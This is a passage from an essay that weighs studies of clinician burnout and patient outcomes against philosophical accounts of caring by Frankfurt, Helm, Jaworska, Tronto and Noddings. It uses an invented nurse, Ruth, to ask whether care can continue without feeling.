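But 81 of the 85 studies measured everything only once, so, like most surveys of nurses' emotional labor, they leave cause and effect in doubt. AONL's *Nurse burnout tied to lower patient safety, study finds* reports that the link between burnout and quality of care grew more negative over three decades, despite many efforts to improve care. That could mean that burnout has become more harmful, or that working conditions have worsened for both nurses and patients.

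### How much of the effect is real

In *Evidence Relating Health Care Provider Burnout and Quality of Care*, Tawfik, Scheid and colleagues (2019) reviewed 123 publications covering 241,553 health workers. They found 114 different pairings of a burnout measure with a quality measure. Burnout was associated with poorer care in 58 of these and with better care in six, while the other 50 showed no significant effect.

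Tawfik and colleagues also checked whether more of the published studies reported statistically significant results than would be expected. They estimated that 62% should, based on the size of the studies and a plausible guess at the true effect, but 73% did. The excess was largest for the least rigorous measures of quality. An excess like this suggests that some researchers didn't publish null results, or tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result. In an interview, *How Much Does Physician Burnout Affect Quality of Health Care?*, Tawfik said that burnout research is especially prone to this because many studies don't specify their methods in advance.

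The relationship still looked "moderately strong" to him, as he said in Healio's *Effect of burnout on quality of care may be exaggerated* (2019). The 50 null results don't show that burnout is harmless, since a small study can easily miss a real effect.

A more damaging criticism is that few of the studies used formally recorded outcomes. In *Burnout and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2026) looked for such outcomes in the studies behind eight reviews. They found them in four of the 85 studies in the nurse meta-analysis. One study linked burnout to more failures to rescue, which are deaths after a complication that staff might have treated in time. Another, on wards for long-term patients, had mixed results. The other two found no link, one with mortality and the other with adverse events. So even the pooled figures for falls and infections must rest mainly on what nurses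 remembered or believed.

*Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes* (Mangory, Ali and colleagues, 2021) found 11 studies of doctors that relied on observation or records. Four showed a clear link between burnout and a worse outcome, six showed none, and one was mixed.

One of the six helps explain much of the other literature. Trained observers collected and rated the medication errors of trainee pediatricians at three US hospitals. The burned-out trainees made errors at about the same rate as the others. But Montgomery and colleagues note that doctors with higher burnout scores in this study reported more errors than the charts suggested. If burned-out people are hard on themselves, a survey that asks about both burnout and errors will find a link even when their patients are no worse off. Feeling bad about a mistake can also cause burnout, which would produce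 the same link.

In the same study, depressed trainees made 6.2 times as many errors as those who were not depressed. A two-year study of 1,988 doctors, nurses and care workers in 31 French intensive care units also found that errors were related to symptoms of depression but not to burnout. This makes poor records of errors a less likely explanation for the null findings on burnout, since the same records were good enough to show a link with depression.

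Records are also hard to interpret. A ward with more reported incidents may have more accidents, or its staff may be more diligent about reporting them. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that exhausted people in an unsafe workplace sometimes become extra watchful. Israeli family doctors with more burnout, for example, sent more patients for tests and to specialists. Mangory and colleagues treat this as a worse outcome because many such referrals are unnecessary, but they admit that a second opinion can help a patient.

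### Tired doctors and callous doctors

*Relationship Between Physician Burnout and the Quality and Cost of Care* (Casalino, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the study that comes closest to the question of feeling. It used a survey of 1,064 American family doctors seeking to renew their board certification, who reported how often they felt burned out from their work and how often they felt they had become more callous toward people. According to Weill Cornell Medicine's *Burnout May Lead Family Doctors to Leave Medicine*, doctors have to complete these surveys to keep their certification, so the most exhausted could not ignore the questions.

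Casalino and colleagues matched the answers to insurance claims from Medicare, the US public program that mainly covers people over 65. More than 32,000 patients were involved, as Becker's Hospital Review notes, or about 30 per doctor. The claims gave four outcomes:

- hospital admissions that good outpatient care could have prevented
- emergency visits of the same preventable kind
- readmissions within 30 days of leaving hospital
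- the total yearly cost of a patient's care

The researchers expected all four to get worse as burnout or callousness became more frequent, because they thought a burned-out doctor might give patients less time or effort. They expected the effect to be strongest among patients who also qualified for Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes.

Burnout had no consistent relationship with the outcomes measured. Patients of doctors at every level of burnout tended to have fewer preventable admissions and readmissions than patients of doctors who never felt burned out. Few of these differences were statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that burned-out doctors give better care. But the results do count against the idea that exhaustion quickly makes doctors careless.

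Casalino and colleagues offered two explanations. Conscientious doctors may burn out because they put more effort into their patients and worry about them more, especially when they are short of time. Or some doctors may be resilient enough to feel burned out and still do what their patients need. In the first case, the doctor still feels for her patients, and that is part of what wears her out. Only the second looks like care sustained by commitment without feeling, and even a resilient doctor may still feel a great deal for her patients.

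Healthcare Dive reports that 2.4% of the doctors felt callous every day, and that their patients did have worse outcomes. The researchers suggested that burned-out doctors are often concerned about their patients, whereas doctors who feel callous every day may not be.

This finding rests on about 25 doctors (2.4% of the sample of 1,064), who would have had fewer than 800 of the patients between them. A few frail patients having a bad winter could have produced the difference. *Does physician burnout affect the quality of patient care?* (Bendix, 2022) describes the connection as only slightly stronger than the one for burnout, and reports that callousness had no consistent relationship with outcomes across the whole sample.

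The question about callousness is also ambiguous. A doctor who says she has "become more callous" may have lost her sympathy, her commitment or both, or she may only be brisk where she used to be tender. To learn whether care continues after feeling is lost, researchers would have to separate numb doctors who still try hard from those who have stopped trying, but the survey had no question about effort.

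### When researchers score depersonalization separately

Some other studies also report depersonalization separately from exhaustion. They don't agree with one another.

| Staff | Outcome | Did depersonalization go with a worse result? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners, Denmark | Patients switching to another doctor | Yes | Mangory and colleagues |
| General practitioners, Denmark | Hospital stays that better outpatient care might have prevented | Yes | Mangory and colleagues |
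| Intensive care staff, Switzerland | Deaths compared with the expected number | No, although exhaustion did | Mangory and colleagues |
| General practitioners, Netherlands | Warmth and eye contact on video | No | Mangory and colleagues |
| Surgeons | Errors that the surgeons reported themselves | No | Montgomery and colleagues |

The Danish finding about switching is probably the most telling. The researchers used data from a national register and excluded patients who had changed doctors because they had moved house. Patients were more likely to leave doctors who were more depersonalized, but not doctors who were more exhausted. They seem to have tolerated tiredness but objected to something that goes with detachment, perhaps the doctor's manner or signs that she was overlooking things. *Correlates of physician burnout across regions and specialties* mentions an American study with similar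 results, in which patients of more depersonalized physicians were less satisfied and took longer to recover after leaving hospital.

The Dutch study gives some reason to doubt that detached doctors overlook what is troubling a patient. Researchers watched videotaped consultations by 142 general practitioners. Doctors who felt they were accomplishing little made less eye contact and were less warm. But doctors who scored high on exhaustion and depersonalization talked about psychosocial problems more than their colleagues did. If Halpern's argument is right, detached doctors should do this less. Still, these doctors may have brought up the subject while the patients held back, or knowing about the camera may have made the doctors more thorough than usual.

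A few researchers have measured empathy itself. *Descriptive study of association between quality of care and empathy and burnout* compared the official quality scores of 108 family doctors and 112 nurses in the Spanish district of Lleida. Out of a possible 1,000 points, those with low empathy averaged 672.8 and those with high empathy 654.4. Those with high burnout averaged 702, against 671 for those with low burnout. None of the differences was significant, so the study provides no evidence that clinicians with low empathy or high burnout scored worse.

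Mangory and colleagues describe three more studies in which empathy made no detectable difference to how doctors handled antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections, sick leave, and blood tests for prostate cancer in healthy men. A doctor can decide all three by following the guidelines, so these studies are a weak test of Halpern's worry.

### Burned out and still engaged

Willard-Grace, Knox and colleagues (2021), in *Primary Care Clinician Burnout and Engagement*, found that burned-out clinicians have not always lost interest in their jobs. They surveyed clinicians in two San Francisco health systems and compared the answers of 182 of them with their patients' medical records. Most were doctors, and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

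Willard-Grace and colleagues counted a clinician as burned out if she scored high on exhaustion or cynicism, which is close to depersonalization. About half of the clinicians did. The clinical measures were whether patients were up to date on cancer screening and had their diabetes and blood pressure under control. Burnout did not predict any of these, and neither did exhaustion or cynicism alone.

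More strangely, patients gave the best ratings to clinicians who were both burned out and highly engaged. These clinicians scored 7% to 9% above the average of the others on communication, overall rating of the clinician, and whether the patient would recommend the clinic. When the researchers described this group to people in the two health systems, nearly everyone thought they knew who these clinicians were. One person explained that "when a patient is in front of you, that is all you see."

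This finding fits the view that commitment can sustain care when a person is worn out, but the group included only 16 clinicians, and only 12% to 13% of patients returned the survey. Clinicians counted as "engaged" only if they gave a 9 or 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the clinic as a place to work. A doctor who was devoted to her patients but thought the clinic was badly managed would have counted as unengaged.

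The remark about seeing only the patient is also evidence against the view that these clinicians act on will alone. A clinician whose attention goes entirely to her patient may feel quite a lot at the time and have no feeling left when she gets home.

Mangory and colleagues describe something similar as a possible reason for their six null results. According to conservation of resources theory, people with too little energy protect what matters most to them and let other things go. Doctors learn to put patients first, so they may keep up the quality of their work while their home life suffers, and burnout is associated with more family conflict. On this theory, patient care should only begin to suffer late, once doctors have used up their reserves. That would fit studies that find no visible harm from moderate burnout. It also means that doctors who lack energy may only be able to stay committed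 for a limited time.

### Other reasons why harm might not show

Colleagues and office systems could have hidden worse care by burned-out clinicians, which would make the null results less informative. The San Francisco clinics had a financial stake in meeting the same screening and blood pressure targets that the researchers used, and had hired staff and built patient registries to do so. If a computer flags a woman as overdue for a mammogram and an assistant phones her, her doctor's burnout would have little effect on whether she gets one.

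Intensive care offers some support for this explanation. A unit can probably cope with one exhausted nurse, because others will check her work or take over a difficult patient, but it has nobody to fall back on when everyone is exhausted. The Swiss study averaged exhaustion across units and found that more exhausted units had more deaths than expected. The French study found no link between burnout and errors among the staff. Montgomery and colleagues think unit averages are better suited to studying outcomes such as deaths, since keeping a very sick patient alive is a group effort. They interpret widespread exhaustion mainly as a sign of bad working conditions. Having too few nurses on a shift can both exhaust the staff and kill patients, without the exhaustion causing the deaths.

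In family medicine, the case that teams compensate for doctors' burnout is weaker. *The Association of Teamlets and Teams with Physician Burnout and Patient Outcomes* (Casalino, Jung and colleagues, 2023) studied "teamlets," in which a doctor always works with the same member of staff. Patients of doctors with a teamlet or a larger team did not have consistently different outcomes from other patients. If teams were protecting the patients of burned-out doctors, one might expect them to show some benefit overall. The test isn't decisive, because teams might help only the patients of burned-out doctors.

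Another possibility is that the worst affected have already left. CIDRAP's *Nearly half of US family physicians report burnout* describes a study of 19,929 American family doctors, in which 5.4% of those with burnout stopped practicing within a year, compared with 3.7% of the others. About 95 of 100 burned-out doctors are therefore still seeing patients after a year, so too few leave in that time to explain why those who remain look normal. Departures could matter more over a career. If those rates held for ten years and no doctor's burnout status changed, about 57 of 100 burned-out doctors would still be practicing, compared with 69 of 100 others. The few doctors who would do real harm might be among the first to leave, and surveys would then miss them.

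The usual definition of burnout has a related flaw. Mangory and colleagues explain that the psychologist Christina Maslach, whose questionnaire most researchers use, surveyed people who were at work and called the top third "high burnout." Her sample therefore left out anyone too ill to work. A doctor who scores above that cutoff may only be more tired than most doctors who are managing, and still be far from losing all feeling.

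Sorting people into two groups also discards information. The studies that found clear harm mostly used the full range of burnout scores, or at least several levels, while many of those that found no effect used a single cut-off. The lost information could plausibly have hidden real harm to patients, but the Medicare study used seven levels and still found no consistent effect.

### Comfort, dignity and neglect

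Most of the outcomes discussed so far would not capture an old man lying in a wet bed for two hours because nobody came, as long as he didn't fall, catch an infection or go back to hospital. For someone who is dying or cannot look after himself, much of what makes a day good or bad depends on things like this.

The findings on missed care come closest to measuring whether burned-out clinicians give worse care. The link between burnout and missed care was the second strongest in the nurse meta-analysis, at −0.58. *Healthcare workers’ sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* considers four reviews of missed or inappropriate care, and in three of them at least one part of burnout was associated with more of these problems. A nurse with too little time has to leave something out, and she will probably give the insulin before she combs anyone's hair. The damage may well fall first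 on comfort, which hospital records cover least. Here too, though, the lack of time may explain both the burnout and the missed care.

Montgomery and colleagues use the scandal at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England to illustrate what can happen when a workforce runs out of energy. Widespread failures in basic care there between 2005 and 2009 led to avoidable harm and deaths. The scandal led to a public inquiry into the trust's culture, leadership and oversight, and it would be wrong to blame such a collapse on individual nurses who had stopped feeling for their patients.

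Evidence on neglect in nursing homes is sparse and contradictory, even though residents there depend on the same staff for months or years. In the long-term wards included in the nurse meta-analysis, greater staff exhaustion was associated with more pneumonia and more pressure ulcers, which can develop when nobody turns a patient in bed. There was some sign of more tube feeding and more urinary catheters where nurses felt they were accomplishing less, though each link appeared in only one of two analyses. Both procedures can be medically necessary, but they can also save an overstretched nurse from spending half an hour spoon-feeding a patient or taking the patient to the toilet again, with some loss of dignity for the patient.

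By contrast, LeadingAge's *Study finds direct link between nurse burnout and negative care outcomes* mentions a study of 90 nursing homes that found no link between burnout and the harms it examined. Abuse is even harder to assess. The nurse meta-analysis reports no association between burnout and "patient abuse," but that phrase could also cover abuse of nurses by patients. Data on pressure ulcers and catheters don't show whether somebody handled a resident roughly or mocked her for being slow.

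The nurse meta-analysis also excluded nursing assistants, as Firth notes. In many care homes and community services, assistants and support workers make up most of the staff. They do much of the washing, feeding and dressing, so they would be the first to notice or cause a lapse in that care.

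## Three accounts of what care is

A nurse's patients may do well even though she no longer feels anything for them. A patient's son could know exactly what she did on each shift, with complete records of every fall, infection and missed wash, and still wonder whether she cares. The answer depends partly on what care is, and philosophers disagree about that.

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. Ruth is a nurse on a hospital ward for older people. For six months she has felt nothing for her patients, neither pity when they are in pain nor pleasure when they go home. She still speaks kindly to them and turns immobile patients on schedule. One morning she notices that a man who always finishes his tea has left it for the second day running. She sends off a urine sample, which shows an infection that two colleagues had missed.

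Halpern would doubt that a nurse who feels nothing could keep noticing things like the tea. In this case we assume that Ruth can, so the only remaining question is whether she cares.

### A commitment of the will

The volitional account holds that caring about something means being committed in one's will to its good. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) contrasts caring with merely wanting. A person may want to flick a crumb off the table, and do so, without caring about it. She wouldn't mind if the urge went away first. When she cares about something, she also wants to keep wanting it. She feels that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and she is disposed to revive it if it starts to fade. Frankfurt calls this "a commitment to the desire."

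This could describe Ruth rather well. If on bad mornings she reminds herself what a pressure ulcer does to an old woman's heel, because she doesn't want to become a nurse to whom it makes no difference, she is doing what Frankfurt takes caring to involve. MacIver (2025), in a notebook entry on the same distinction, goes further, suggesting that someone can care about her work while too burned out to want to do it well, though Ruth still wants to.

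Feeling has a minor role in this account. Frankfurt treats love as a form of caring, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) quotes him as saying that love "is neither affective nor cognitive. It is volitional." He means that love has less to do with how things make a person feel than with fairly stable motives that shape her preferences and limit what she will do.

Frankfurt holds that nobody can start or stop loving by choosing to, and that people can't help caring about some things. Marta Szabat, writing in Polish, quotes his remark that what a person cares about reveals her will better than her decisions do, since a decision may show only what she intends her will to be. So Ruth's commitment, if she has one, is something she doesn't choose or force herself into at the start of each shift. It would show more clearly in what she cannot bring herself to do, such as walk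 past a call bell on her way home.

Frankfurt also thinks that people can disown what goes on in their minds. He imagines a father who has a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. The impulse is real, but the father doesn't want to kill his son and has no reason to, because he doesn't accept the desire as his. Ruth might regard her numbness similarly, as something that has happened to her. Frankfurt is writing about unwelcome thoughts and desires rather than missing feelings, but his reasoning seems to apply to both. It wouldn't apply to a nurse who had gone numb and was glad of it.

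On his account, there may still be something wrong with Ruth's situation. He thinks a person's will is free when she acts on the motive she wants to act on. One of his examples is a man who wants to act from warmth but finds himself acting from envy. Ruth's motives are much better than envy, but if she would rather be moved by affection, she doesn't quite have the will she wants.

The verdict also depends on what Ruth is committed to. Frankfurt points out that people care about many things only as a means to something else, and Ruth might care about her patients' skin because ulcers count against the ward. Or she might care about being a good nurse. For Frankfurt, loving someone partly means treating the fact that an action would do that person good as an especially strong reason to do it. Imagine that Ruth is scheduled to turn a woman at two o'clock, but the woman has just fallen asleep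 after a terrible night. A nurse committed to the schedule would wake her, while one committed to the woman would at least hesitate, though she may still decide that the woman's skin can't wait. The fact that Ruth looked at the untouched tea counts in her favor here, because it wasn't on any schedule.

### A disposition to feel

On the emotional account, caring about something means, at least in part, being disposed to feel certain emotions about it. Packard (2023), in *Marginal Agents*, illustrates the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's version with a son who cares about his father. The son is happy when his father does well and sad when his father suffers.

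Jaworska (2007), in *Caring and Internality*, argues that caring can't depend on considering which of your desires you want to keep. Young children and people with Alzheimer's disease may be unable to do this, yet they can care about things. Frankfurt had grouped small children with animals as "wantonly unreflective" creatures who do whatever they feel the strongest urge to do. That is hard to reconcile with a two-year-old who gives up a toy because she knows it will please her friend.

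Packard retells Jaworska's example of Mrs. Rogoff, who had been an excellent cook and developed dementia in her early eighties. She became upset whenever her housekeeper, Fran, took over the cooking, and Fran found small kitchen tasks for her. Mrs. Rogoff probably couldn't have formed a policy about her desires, but her distress makes it very hard to deny that she cared about being a cook.

Jaworska's second argument, also in Packard's summary, is that people sometimes discover that they care about something, which they would already have known if caring required them to have endorsed it on reflection. The argument works less well against Frankfurt, who says that a person's responses to her own desires needn't be very thoughtful and can occur without her full awareness. On this view, a nurse could be committed to a patient for weeks and realize it only when his bed is empty.

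The argument from children is stronger, but it shows that feeling can be enough for caring without reflection, not that commitment can't be enough without feeling. Mrs. Rogoff has the emotions but is losing the ability to manage her commitments, while Ruth manages her commitments but has lost the emotions, and perhaps both care. Excluding Ruth requires the further claim that caring is the same sort of thing in everyone. The philosopher Jeffrey Seidman makes a similar claim. He finds it implausible that one thing holds the parts of caring together in a small child and something entirely different does so in an adult. That is a fair presumption, but people often begin doing something on impulse and later do it on principle.

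Bennett Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, attacks the volitional account more directly by arguing that a person can will something without caring about it. His main example is Martin, an executive who is devoted to his job and finds time with his wife and children a chore. Martin can see that he and his children are missing something, but he feels no great loss. He resolves to spend more time at home and to come to care about what interests his family. He can make himself go to his daughter's soccer game on Saturday but can't make himself care about it by then, so caring must be something other than willing.

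Helm drew much of the example from case studies of doctors and medical students. He made Martin an executive to avoid the ethical questions that arise if a doctor gives patients less care.

Two shorter cases support the same conclusion. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, many people forced themselves to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, although they were visibly disturbed. They willed something they cared about not doing. And a person might want to be someone who wants to help the victims of a distant famine, have no conflicting desire, and still not care about the famine.

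Frankfurt can probably accept what the Milgram case shows. He never thought that forcing oneself to do something amounted to caring about it, and the people giving the shocks were hardly wholehearted. The famine case is a stronger objection, at least to an earlier version of his view, on which caring means wholeheartedly deciding to endorse a desire. In his later lectures he also expects people who care to revive a fading desire, which the person in the famine case may never bother to do. Ruth does bother, so she has a stronger claim to care than that person, but she could still be in Martin's position.

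Seidman describes a woman who meets the conditions of even the later version. She wants a man to do well, wants that desire to last, and is disposed to keep it going. But she has no disposition to feel distress if he suffers, or to feel any of the other emotions that usually go with concern. Seidman takes it that she doesn't care about him. Many people will agree, but someone who already thinks that Ruth cares has little reason to, because the two women are so alike.

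Helm himself thinks caring consists in a pattern of emotions and desires. Someone who cares about a goal is afraid when something threatens it, hopeful when it comes within reach, angry at people who get in the way and frustrated by repeated failure. No single emotion makes the pattern, and a person can have mixed feelings and still care, like a rejected father who wishes he didn't love his child so much. But the desires and emotions have to be largely consistent with each other. Ruth pursues her patients' good but reacts to their pain as though their good didn't matter to her, which Helm would regard as a kind of irrationality. If the mismatch is bad enough, he thinks, it no longer makes sense to say that she cares.

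### Whether caring can outlast numbness

A defender of the emotional account can still say that Ruth cares, because the account is about what a person is disposed to feel, and a disposition can exist without showing. A wine glass in thick padding is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Helm counts the emotions a person would have as well as those she does have, and he rules out caring only in someone who would not respond emotionally "no matter what." Exhaustion could be keeping Ruth from feeling pity as the padding keeps the glass from breaking. If three weeks' leave would bring back her pity, she was disposed to feel it all along and so never stopped caring about her patients.

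This reply is plausible but easy to stretch too far. Almost anyone would feel for Ruth's patients under some conditions, such as after a different childhood, but that doesn't mean everyone cares about them. Martin might come to love his daughter's soccer after a year of trying, but he doesn't care about it yet. The line should probably fall between removing an obstacle to feeling and acquiring a new disposition to feel. Rest would remove an obstacle for Ruth, just as unpacking the glass removes the padding. Martin's year of trying is more like replacing a steel cup with a glass one.

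We can't tell which description fits Ruth from her six months of numbness or, on Helm's account, from any shame she feels about it. Helm distinguishes caring about something from caring *that* one cares about it, which he calls valuing and which shows in emotions like pride, shame and remorse. Cats and dogs care about things but can't value caring about them. Martin is nearly the opposite, since he wants to care about his family's interests but doesn't yet, or not enough. If Ruth is ashamed that she no longer feels anything, she values caring about her patients, whether or not she still cares about them.

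Léa Salje argues in *Minding the Children* that the kind of empathy involved in looking after young children is liable to disable the carer's normal emotional functioning. If nursing can do something similar, Ruth may have gone numb because she paid her patients so much attention. In that case it would be unfair to read her numbness as indifference, and its cause would be good evidence that she cared about them last year, though it wouldn't establish that she cares about them now.

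The volitional account has a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who explain love by desires can treat the emotions as consequences of those desires, because someone who wants a thing badly is crushed when it goes wrong. If so, the fact that Ruth went half a year without being crushed by anything is some evidence that she doesn't want her patients' good as much as her conduct suggests. Anyone who uses Frankfurt's account to defend her will also have to say that exhaustion is blocking a feeling she would normally have.

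So if Ruth is only exhausted, both sides can say that she cares. They disagree if the disposition is permanently lost. Suppose she takes a year off, sleeps well, and enjoys the company of her sister and her dog as much as ever. She then goes back and works exactly as before, but still feels nothing for any patient. Frankfurt could say that she cares about her patients, but Helm and Seidman could not.

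Ordinary speech doesn't clearly favor either side. If a mother would feel nothing on hearing that her son had died, whatever the circumstances, most people would say that she didn't care about him, even if she had fed him well. They might be less sure about Ruth, perhaps because they expect less feeling from a nurse than from a mother, or because they say "she cares about her patients" to praise reliable work.

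### Attention and reasons

Seidman's theory starts from a puzzle about Helm's. Fear, hope, relief and grief are very different states, so something must make them parts of one attitude. Helm answers that rational requirements connect them, so that someone who was afraid for a thing ought to feel relief once the danger has passed. Seidman borrows Helm's example of Mia, who is afraid for her Ming vase during an earthquake and relieved when it stops.

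Seidman thinks no special rule has to link these emotions. A precious vase gives Mia a reason to be afraid while the ground is shaking and a reason to be relieved afterwards. If she keeps her attention on the vase and responds to the reasons that come up, she will have both emotions in the right order. He concludes that caring consists of two dispositions, to attend to something and to respond to the reasons that bear on it. The emotions that go with caring are some of those responses.

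Ruth plainly has the first disposition, or she wouldn't have noticed the tea. She has only part of the second, because the cold tea is a reason both to send off a sample and to worry about the man, and she acts without worrying. Seidman would count this against her if she had no disposition to worry at all.

However, he also thinks that many reasons for emotion make a feeling appropriate without requiring it. A stranger's baby gives a passerby a reason to be delighted, but one who feels no delight has made no mistake. A child one has taken responsibility for may be different. A nurse's patients seem to fall between the two, because she has accepted responsibility for them, but only for the length of a shift and along with a whole ward of others.

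Somebody could also keep Seidman's emphasis on attention and reasons but drop his view that the responses must include emotions. Ruth would then care about her patients without qualification. *Five Theses About Caring* leaves a similar possibility open. It argues that caring isn't an emotion, that some animals can care, and that caring can't be reduced to belief, desire or emotion. But it argues by elimination, which gives little help in deciding whether Ruth is in the state that remains. A state that isn't an emotion can also still require the capacity for emotion, as a grudge arguably does.

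### Care as the work of meeting needs

On the practice account, care is the activity of meeting another's needs well. Feminist theorists developed it partly to draw attention to who does the washing and feeding, and on what terms. In 1990, Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto defined caring as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. They divided caring into four phases, all of which appear in Ruth's dealings with the man on her ward.

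| Phase | What it involves | What happens on Ruth's ward |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Noticing that someone has a need | Ruth sees the full cup and suspects that the man is ill |
| Taking care of | Accepting responsibility for doing something about it | She decides not to leave it for the next shift |
| Care-giving | Doing the work | She takes the sample, gives him his antibiotics and helps him drink |
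| Care-receiving | The recipient's response, which helps to show whether the care worked | He is finishing his tea again by the weekend |

None of the phases is a feeling. Even "caring about" here means noticing a need, which is much less than Frankfurt or Helm means by the phrase. Tronto later matched the phases with the moral qualities of attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. She worried that people who think of care mainly as an emotion or an attitude will sentimentalize it and treat it as a private matter. Including competence may seem harsh, because it means that a devoted nurse who keeps tearing her patients' skin when she turns them is not caring well.

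Diemut Bubeck's definition is narrower. To care for someone is to meet a need that the person couldn't possibly meet for herself, through an activity in which face-to-face contact is crucial. By that test, cooking for a healthy husband is a service, while spoon-feeding a patient who can't hold a spoon is care. Bubeck doesn't require an emotional bond. Daniel Engster defines care as helping people to satisfy their vital biological needs, develop and keep basic capabilities such as speech and movement, and avoid unnecessary suffering. He adds that carers should do this attentively, responsively and respectfully, but they could treat people this way without warmth. Ruth easily meets both definitions.

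Definitions like Bubeck's may be too easy to satisfy. If a man feeds his aunt well only to stay in her will, he still meets her needs and so counts as caring for her. A machine that turned her in bed on time would also count if the definition didn't require care to come from a person. Virginia Held, who regards care as a value as well as a practice, objects to such definitions for roughly this reason. She agrees that care has to be effective, but she also asks whether the carer has the right motive.

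Ruth can have a good motive without feeling warmth. She had one if she sent off the sample because the man seemed ill and she wanted him to get better. If she did it because a missed infection would come up at her appraisal, her motive was wrong, even though her actions were the same. So whether Ruth meets Held's condition depends on what she is committed to. Held also values the relationship between the two people, including trust and mutual concern. Held could therefore think that something is missing between Ruth and her patients without denying that Ruth's work is care.

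*Care as a Thick Ethical Concept* (Chadha-Sridhar, 2023) describes a conflict between theorists who present care as a social practice full of inequality and injustice and those who present it as a moral value or ideal. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do. People who disagree about whether Ruth gives care may therefore mean different things. One who says she does may only be describing her work between seven and three, while another who denies it may be withholding praise. *Notes on Care*, an online post about the virtues, similarly suggests that acting to promote someone's well-being looks more like a skill, while being a caring person, the sort who stops the car to check that everyone is all right, is a virtue.

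### Noddings on caring with effort

Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, combines feeling and will in a way that suits Ruth's case. In *Caring* (1984) she distinguishes natural caring from ethical caring. Natural caring is what a mother usually does when she hears her baby crying and wants to go to him. Sometimes a carer lacks this desire because she is worn out or dislikes the person who needs her. She may then remember times when she cared for someone or someone cared for her. Those memories give her an idea of herself at her best, and she tries to live up to it. Noddings calls this ethical caring and regards it as real caring.

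If Ruth keeps going by remembering the nurse who sat with her grandmother, or how she herself was with patients in her first year, then she is caring in the ethical sense. This kind of caring depends on feeling, but the feeling can be in the past, both hers and other people's. A nurse who had never felt anything for anyone, and for whom nobody had ever cared, would have no such memories, even if she turned her patients just as punctually as Ruth. Noddings would find it hard to explain her work as ethical caring. Frankfurt would have less difficulty, because when he writes about how people take responsibility for their characters, he says that what counts is a person's current effort to manage herself, not how she came to be as she is.

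Noddings makes further demands that Ruth may not meet. The carer has to be "engrossed" in the other person, which means receiving what he is going through instead of just working it out. Her energy has to go toward his needs and projects, and the care is complete only if he recognizes it in some way. Ruth's attention to the tea looks like a good start. But Noddings describes engrossment partly as feeling with the other person, and it's unclear how far someone who feels nothing can do that. Noddings also considers natural caring better than effortful caring, and she wants the effort to help restore it. She would presumably be troubled that Ruth has made the effort for six months with no sign of natural caring returning.

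### Caring about someone and caring for them

Much of the disagreement arises because "care" has two meanings. Caring *about* someone means having an attitude toward them, whether that attitude is will, feeling or something else. Caring *for* someone means looking after them. A son who lives abroad may care about his father enough to lie awake worrying, yet only phone him on Sundays. The agency worker who washes and feeds the father cares for him, but may have met him that morning and not care about him at all.

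This distinction resolves some of the disputes. Bubeck says that care needs no emotional bond, and Jaworska thinks that to care is to be emotionally bound up with something, but both could be right, because Bubeck is talking about looking after people and Jaworska about an attitude. Ruth certainly cares for her patients in Bubeck's sense, because she turns them, feeds them and finds their infections. If a patient's daughter complains that Ruth doesn't care, the ward manager can't refute her by producing a spotless chart, because she could be right about Ruth's attitude even if Ruth's work is faultless.

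Caring for someone can also lead to caring about them. In an interview (Gopnik and Feigelson, 2025), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik says that people love children because they care for them, rather than the other way around. Fathers, grandparents and others help raise human babies, so something has to prime all these carers to feel the emotions that go with caring for a child.

Helm describes a slower route for Martin. He can go to his daughter's games and copy the reactions of someone who cares, much as Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to behave as if they did. At first Martin cheers because he thinks he ought to. If he eventually stops thinking this and cheers because his daughter has scored, the emotion is genuine. This is not guaranteed, and Ruth has kept doing the work while her feeling went away. She also has much less time with a patient who leaves after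 a week than a parent has with a child.

The distinction doesn't settle whether Ruth cares *about* her patients. Frankfurt, Helm and Jaworska are all describing that attitude but disagree about what it consists of, so their dispute is not just about words.

It is also an open question whether a nurse can care for people well without caring about them. For many tasks she clearly can, since an insulin injection works the same way whatever she feels. But some patients also need a certain attitude from the people looking after them. A dying man may need clean sheets and morphine, and he may also need his dying to matter to somebody there. Bubeck and Engster could hardly leave that need out of their accounts just because it is hard to chart. Ruth may be able to meet it if he needs someone who is committed to him and will stay until the end, but she can only pretend if he needs someone to be sad.

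## What detached care proves about feeling

Nurses like Ruth may seem to prove that care doesn't require feeling. Nurses often show warmth they don't feel, and some have stopped feeling much for their patients, but many of them still look after people well. One might conclude that a good will and good conduct are enough for care.

That conclusion could mean at least three things:

- A single act of care needs no feeling at the time.
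- A person can care over a long period without feeling.
- A being that has never felt anything can care.

The claims get stronger down the list, and evidence that establishes one of them may do nothing for the next.

### How far the human cases go

A single act of care does not require feeling. A nurse pressing on a wound to stop the bleeding is thinking about the wound. Parents change diapers at four in the morning without feeling tender, and the nurse in Reed's study went to work on one of the worst days of her life because she felt obligated to. Hardly anyone denies that such acts are possible. Even philosophers who tie care to emotion, such as Helm and Jaworska, can accept them, because they require a disposition to feel, which a person can have while feeling nothing.

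Showing that someone can care for months or years without feeling is much harder. Researchers would have to follow a nurse for that long, establish that she felt nothing for her patients throughout, and check that they still received good care. None of the studies of nurses and doctors described so far did all of this. The claim is still plausible, because it fits the family doctors who felt burned out but whose patients showed no consistent harm. It would also be odd if people could care without feeling for a night but never for a year.

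*Persona-mediated dissociation*, a paper about sex workers, gives one reason for doubt. It cites research in which surface acting was not enough to sustain a role that has to convince people over time, and deep acting worked better. So a nurse whose patients have found her warm for ten years has probably worked on her feelings for at least some of that time. But she could stop trying to seem warm and still turn her patients in bed, so the limits of surface acting affect her display of warmth more than her care.

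No study of nurses could show that a being that has never felt anything can care, because every nurse has felt fear, comfort and affection. A woman who goes deaf at forty can go on speaking, but that doesn't show that hearing plays no part in learning to talk. People born deaf usually find speech much harder to learn, though they can become just as fluent in sign language. Perhaps a being without feelings could also come to care by some other route.

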